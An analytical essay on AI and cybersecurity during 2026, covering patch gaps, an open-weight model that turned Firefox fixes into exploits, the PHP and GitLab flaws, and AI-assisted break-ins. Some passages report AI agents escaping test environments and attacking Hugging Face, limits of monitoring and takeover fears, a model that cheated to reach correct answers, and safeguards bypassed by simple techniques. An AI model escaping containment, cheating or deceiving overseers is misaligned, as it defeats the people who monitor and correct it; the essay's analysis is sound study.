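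flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blogger's reply, agrees with his recommendations. They include dividing a network into sections, automatically cutting off infected machines and changing passwords regularly. None of them requires AI. They also work however an attacker got in, which makes them useful against flaws that nobody has found yet.

The reply is more critical of Hutchins's evidence. His claim about criminals rests on years of access to their systems, which nobody else can check. He accepts a security company's figures on how fast intruders move through a network but rejects its figure on the use of AI, though both come from the same data. He also omits a case that doesn't fit his argument. According to flyingpenguin, logs published by OALABS in June show that an amateur in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to break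 into at least 14 companies. One case doesn't establish a trend, but it is what Murphy and Stone had feared for firms protected mainly by a shortage of skilled attackers.

Hutchins's history also covers only how fast attacks spread. A worm spreads quickly once someone releases it, but people first have to find a flaw and write the exploit. AI mainly threatens to shorten that earlier stage, which gave careful organisations 59 days to patch before WannaCry. Hutchins is right that automated attacks are old and that ordinary defences can limit them, but that doesn't mean organisations still have as long to prepare.

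### Whether it will be enough for stronger agents

Safety researchers can accept almost everything the practitioners say about the summer's incidents, but they reply that the companies knew of the precautions and did not take them, and that the same precautions may fail against stronger agents. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look for whatever holes remain. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told NPR that AI is improving very fast and nobody yet knows how to control it safely (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026).

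The risk also depends on the number of agents. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that if 10,000 capable agents work together, they will eventually find a way. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping its test environment. The chance that at least one escapes is about 10%. If the next model is ten times as likely to escape, that chance rises to 63%. A separate monitoring system that stops nine out of ten escapes would bring it back to about 10%. A new layer of control can therefore offset an increase in the agents' ability to escape, but the company has to keep adding layers. The example assumes the agents act independently. If they share what they learn, one discovery can help all of them, and the risk is higher.

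Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given the right investment and policies. This position is more realistic than relying on 30-year-old methods, which they say will not be enough. But it depends on companies making the investment, and Kapoor and Narayanan now admit they were too confident that companies would.

The practitioners' case is strongest for tests, because a company can run a dangerous test on machines with no connection to the outside world, and the main drawback is inconvenience. The case is weaker for agents that do a company's everyday programming. They need access to code, tools and often the internet, so sealing them off would make them much less useful. A company therefore has to rely more on monitoring as it gives more of its work to agents.

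Monitoring also has problems. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, Axios reports. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this. According to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), the companies had tightened containment by December, but the ability to detect a loss of control still lagged behind what AI could do.

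Practitioners have good answers to some of the more extreme fears. Coxon told CBS News that people could not unplug a leading model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, almost all of which are in data centres. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", Johnson reports, because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

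These answers don't address Cotra's main worry, that agents could operate secretly on the AI company's own machines. The agents would already have the computers they need, and the police would have no reason to look for them. How likely this is depends on how well the agents can hide and how carefully the company watches, and outsiders can't judge either without access.

The two groups agree more about policy than about the danger. Cotra told Axios that companies need common rules, enforced uniformly and fairly. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want any new law to stop AI companies taking unreasonable risks with the public's security. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. If such a rule had covered harmless escapes from test environments, OpenAI would have had to report what its teams saw in May, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

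## September to December 2026: capable open-weight models and the strain on patching

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and given it only to selected defenders, but less than five months later anyone could download a model that came close to it.

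The release of GLM-5.3 tested symmetric access. From September, attackers and defenders both had the model, though many defenders also had a better one. Project Glasswing couldn't test symmetric access because attackers didn't have Mythos Preview.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level of cyber ability. He relies on that comparison for a larger argument about how dangerous such models are. Some test results support the comparison: GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference small enough to be chance.

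A broader index suggests that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, places it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that makes it comparable to the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag seems to be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, tested the earlier open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

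In May, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. That was roughly right, which supports their view that restrictions on a model don't last.

Z.ai's two-week delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Stronger safeguards might not have helped much in any case, since users can remove them from a model they have downloaded. The researchers accept that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

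*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks. It also reports that in separate tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers.

### Attacking Firefox before the fix arrives

Epoch AI then tested how much an attacker with GLM-5.3 could do during the patch gap. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before users get the new version. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but a reader who understands the code may be able to tell what they repair.

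The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked without help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It had 48 hours to build a web page that would copy a file from any visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report spending more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment.

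Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the patch gap. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next version on 27 October. Fixing that flaw earlier would have stopped those attacks even with the same patch gap, so layered defences still help. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

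No provider's safeguards interrupted the work. The team had described it as a security exercise, and says that apart from that description, a real attacker's requests would have looked the same. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that a model usually can't distinguish harmful use from harmless use.

Mozilla had been one of the best examples of AI helping defenders, having fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. The Epoch AI study shows that each fix Mozilla publishes also gives attackers a clue, which they can use against users who have not yet installed it.

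Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix is equally likely to appear on any day and goes into the next weekly release, it waits three and a half days on average. An attacker who needs between 12 hours and two days to build an exploit would still have about two to three days to use it, on average. That is far shorter than the median of 19 days that Xiao and colleagues measured for Firefox.

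Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them out of test versions faster, and separately publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers review one another's work in public. It also gives less protection than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover the information an attacker needs from compiled Windows programs. The researchers make no claim about the overall offense-defense balance, which their test couldn't settle because it included no defenders.

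### The PHP flaws

October brought so many critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". The most alarming were in PHP, a programming language many websites use to produce their pages. These flaws could let an attacker without a password run code on a web server.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of the week, repeats an estimate that the PHP vulnerabilities affected upwards of 70% of the internet. Counts of exposed systems varied enough that the internet-scanning company Censys published an explanation, *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else* (Lake, 2026). An attacker can't necessarily reach a system just because it runs PHP. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria points out that old routers and storage devices also use PHP, and considers them low risk as long as they aren't open to untrusted networks.

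In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation, which pays for some of the language's upkeep, had noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

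AI ended the stalemate. On 11 August the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying error that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. According to Silcock, the teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws and build the exploits. The Foundation made the repair its top security priority, and users got the patch on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

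AI's part in the discovery is therefore well established, and it mostly helped defenders. A working exploit led an overstretched team to fix a flaw it had put off, even though exploit-writing is usually counted as an attacker's skill. The case also suggests that AI may often lead different people to the same flaw. RAND's older study found that outsiders typically discovered 0.9% of a private collection of flaws within 90 days. Here, three teams reported the same error within 13 days. They were not fully independent, since Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, and one flaw can't establish a rate. But a maintainer who takes 71 days to write a patch can no longer assume that attackers will need longer than that to find the flaw.

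The flaws' identifying numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, shortly before the planned release, and the PHP project brought the patch forward by a day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patch, with mass activity soon after it. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The project patched only four recent versions, so owners of older ones might have to upgrade first, which can break a website. Motheram (2026), also at Censys, considers ageing software the main worry after that month in *Thoughts on Vulnerability Response in the Era of the Vulnpocalypse and PHP2Shell*.

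The attempts mostly failed. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of them by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. The next day Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reported that criminals who control a network of hijacked devices had joined in, still without a confirmed break-in. In the second week Sanabria had seen successful attacks only on decoy systems and thought the publicly available exploits didn't work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that exploitation had been confirmed but the feared wave of break-ins had not happened. Whether the attackers used AI is unknown.

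Much of the documented disruption came from precautions. Japanese banks went offline, and Silcock lists parts of the British government and the Wikimedia Foundation among those affected. The PHP Foundation confirmed that one of the attacks worked with default settings, though some people concluded that the alarm was overblown. They argued, fairly, that many AI-written reports describe "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions. Sanabria says "we lucked out" because the flaws were so hard to exploit.

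### GitLab

Organisations use GitLab to store, test and build their software, so an attacker who breaks into it may be able to alter programs that other people will install. In September attackers began to exploit a GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The American cybersecurity agency gave government bodies three days to patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). Only about a third of the British businesses in Murphy and Stone's survey had a policy of patching within two weeks.

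*GitLab fixes serious vulnerability that exposed software environments to sabotage* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October GitLab fixed another serious flaw and urged customers to upgrade. Later that month, the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, was attacked. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers exploiting a flaw of the highest severity, while *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was also in a copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. A count of upgraded GitLab servers would therefore have wrongly treated Alpine's as safe. It is unknown whether AI played a part in the attack.

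### The Korean lenders and Binance

In the clearest case of criminal use of AI that autumn, an attacker stole personal data on about 68,000 people from seven South Korean lenders over a few weeks around the start of October. The attacks did not depend on any of these flaws. *NSA official turned founder* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced them to ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking agent, which the attacker ran alongside Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a 26-year-old and found no sign of an elite team. The use of AI is established, but an official at the Korea Financial Security Institute stressed that a person had used it as a tool.

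Kaplan argues that AI still needs human direction, and cites a test in which the best of six AI systems completed 16.1% of web attack tasks alone and 33% with more concrete guidance. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because he runs a company that sells the services of human security testers. Even an unreliable tool can be useful to attackers if it is cheap enough to use on many targets. If each figure were the chance of breaking into one company, an attacker who tried seven independently would have a 71% chance of getting into at least one without guidance, and 94% with it.

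Murphy and Stone feared this in 2025, when they argued that scarce skills protected many firms. The case is weaker evidence against open-weight models, because the attacker also used a closed model from a company that can monitor its customers.

The largest reported loss was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals at the end of October. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at $6.34 billion. It is not known whether AI was involved. Thieves have stolen from cryptocurrency companies for years, as Lambert notes, so the size of the theft alone is poor evidence about AI.

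### When patches cause the damage

Large software makers were fixing more flaws than ever. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patching*, calls this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the numbers to keep rising and then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find, though he doesn't know when. He also thinks users now have to install patches "immediately", because AI can turn a patch into an attack.

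Smaller teams had more trouble keeping up. From July to mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps group and check the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Members eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were also strained, and takes this as a sign of "the system working".

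In November a run of failures hit large organisations. On 13 November American aviation authorities stopped every flight in the country for a time. Within days United Airlines, several banks, the National Security Agency and Apple also had problems. Derek Thompson, who had called for extraordinary regulation in May, asked whether this was the expected wave of AI attacks. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) concludes that most of the failures came from companies and agencies rushing to patch their systems. Nanos and colleagues attribute the flight stoppage to a router upgrade. If Thompson is right, AI would be an indirect cause, because it finds the flaws that organisations are rushing to patch. That link is suspected but not established, and Thompson notes that some analysts doubt there were more outages than usual.

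Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert whom Thompson interviewed, says patching quickly is risky because every organisation's systems are different, so a patch that works in one may break something in another. A hypothetical bank that installs 50 updates a month, one in 200 of which causes a failure, has an average of one failure every four months. If the number of updates triples and shorter testing doubles the failure rate, it has six failures every four months.

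The exposure example from 2025, in which a hospital became safer just by patching faster, needs a correction because faster patching leaves less time for testing. Past a certain point, a careful organisation may do more harm by skipping tests than by waiting another day. Tools for testing and undoing updates would make that choice easier, as would the live patching that Lohn recommended, but they get less attention than AI that finds flaws.

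Thompson also wants more people with technical expertise in government, and tells readers to use a password manager and two-factor authentication. These are ordinary resilience measures. He hasn't withdrawn his case for regulation, but his advice on this problem is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

On 6 October, before the PHP flaws became public, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights in April. People had described that model as a new kind of weapon, but GLM-5.3 had by then been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. He wrote that opponents of open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction,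 and that it looked likely to fail.

By 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand were asking whether they had been wrong. Five days later Lambert said he still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and that he wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry works with software, unless the reader already expected a rough period. He also said he should have given more credit to safety researchers who had described the danger reasonably.

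Some critics replied that leading AI safety people had never predicted a true disaster. The warnings Lambert checked support this only in part. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", but Anthropic had written only that the consequences "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert finds more reasonable, though he adds that the chaos has so far been confined to those who run large digital products.

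A bigger weakness in Lambert's argument is that defenders were better prepared in September than in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, they had been searching their software with Mythos Preview for months, and companies such as Mozilla had fixed many of the flaws they found. Attackers who got the model in April would have met software without those fixes. The calm after GLM-5.3 may be partly due to this head start, which would support the decision to restrict Mythos Preview at first. But it may also be due to other obstacles attackers face, such as Lambert's example of the Firefox exploit, where the attacker must still get people to open the page. There is no way to find out how much each reason contributed.

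A month is also a short time to look for harm. Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice its intruders, and Lambert was writing less than six weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Intelligence agencies have strong reasons to stay hidden for longer. Lambert's opponents, in turn, need to say how much harm, and by when, would count as the disaster they had in mind. Otherwise each side will take the October flaws as confirmation of what it already believed.

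### What counts as absorbing a shock

Kapoor and Narayanan had written that society absorbed the arrival of fuzzers and could probably do so again. If absorbing a shock means avoiding a catastrophe, society absorbed Black October. That is a low standard, since a country could meet it even if thousands of its firms lost money and data.

The resilience that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends also includes recovery and adaptation. In the PHP case, websites recovered and the institution in charge changed. The PHP Foundation had created another security team in May and hired more people over the summer. The PHP security team is now moving towards deciding by majority, so that one disagreement can't hold up a repair for months. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the flaw full time. This supports the premise that institutions can adapt, at least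 if somebody funds the work in advance.

It is harder to say whether websites could have withstood a serious attack, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. If AI exposes two flaws as widespread as PHP's every month, and one in ten is easy to exploit, the chance of at least one easy flaw within a year is 92%. Websites got through October, but we can infer little from that about how they would cope with an easily exploited flaw.

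Strain on responders doesn't show whether the shock has been absorbed either, because they would be busy whether the system was catching up or falling behind. The difference would appear in the backlog, and the number of Anthropic's open-source findings not known to be patched tripled between May and November. A fair standard for calling a shock absorbed would be that it does less harm than the last one of similar size, counting the weekends responders work and the outages as well as the break-ins. It is too early to say that this one meets that standard.

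### Encryption that takes years to replace

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public.

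Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, new, and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. AI's role in this case is established, and no attack has followed.

A replacement already exists. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American *post-quantum* standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

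Replacing encryption is harder than installing an ordinary patch. Two systems that communicate must both support the new method, so a bank can't turn off the old one until its customers' and suppliers' systems support the new one. Some devices have the old method built into their hardware. The Heartbleed bug needed a much simpler repair, yet some industrial devices never got it. Switching late also exposes old secrets, because anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the switch can try to read them after learning how to break the old method.

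Withholding the methods is a form of nonproliferation, and here it seems sensible. Defenders can start replacing the algorithms without knowing how the attack works, although knowing which ones are weak would help them set priorities. But secrecy won't last indefinitely. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can. If open-weight models reach a similar level after about seven months, as the recent lag suggests, anybody might be able to look for the same weaknesses by the summer of 2027. By then, the two AI companies would have only just finished their switch, and most hospitals and utilities would probably still be working on theirs.

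### The most neglected defence

A few weeks before that announcement, on 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay on the wider debate. They look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they call for institutional reform.

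The authors describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and events that autumn give this view some support. One of the internet's most important programming languages had depended on a small group who couldn't agree on a repair, and a public grant had paid for its first outside security audit in years. The US government's June order had asked agencies to help weak organisations but provided no new money.

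They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does open-ended ones. This gap puts defenders at a disadvantage in cybersecurity. An exploit is easy to check, but a hospital that installs a patch may not find out for days whether it has disrupted another system. Somebody who knows the hospital has to decide whether to take that risk.
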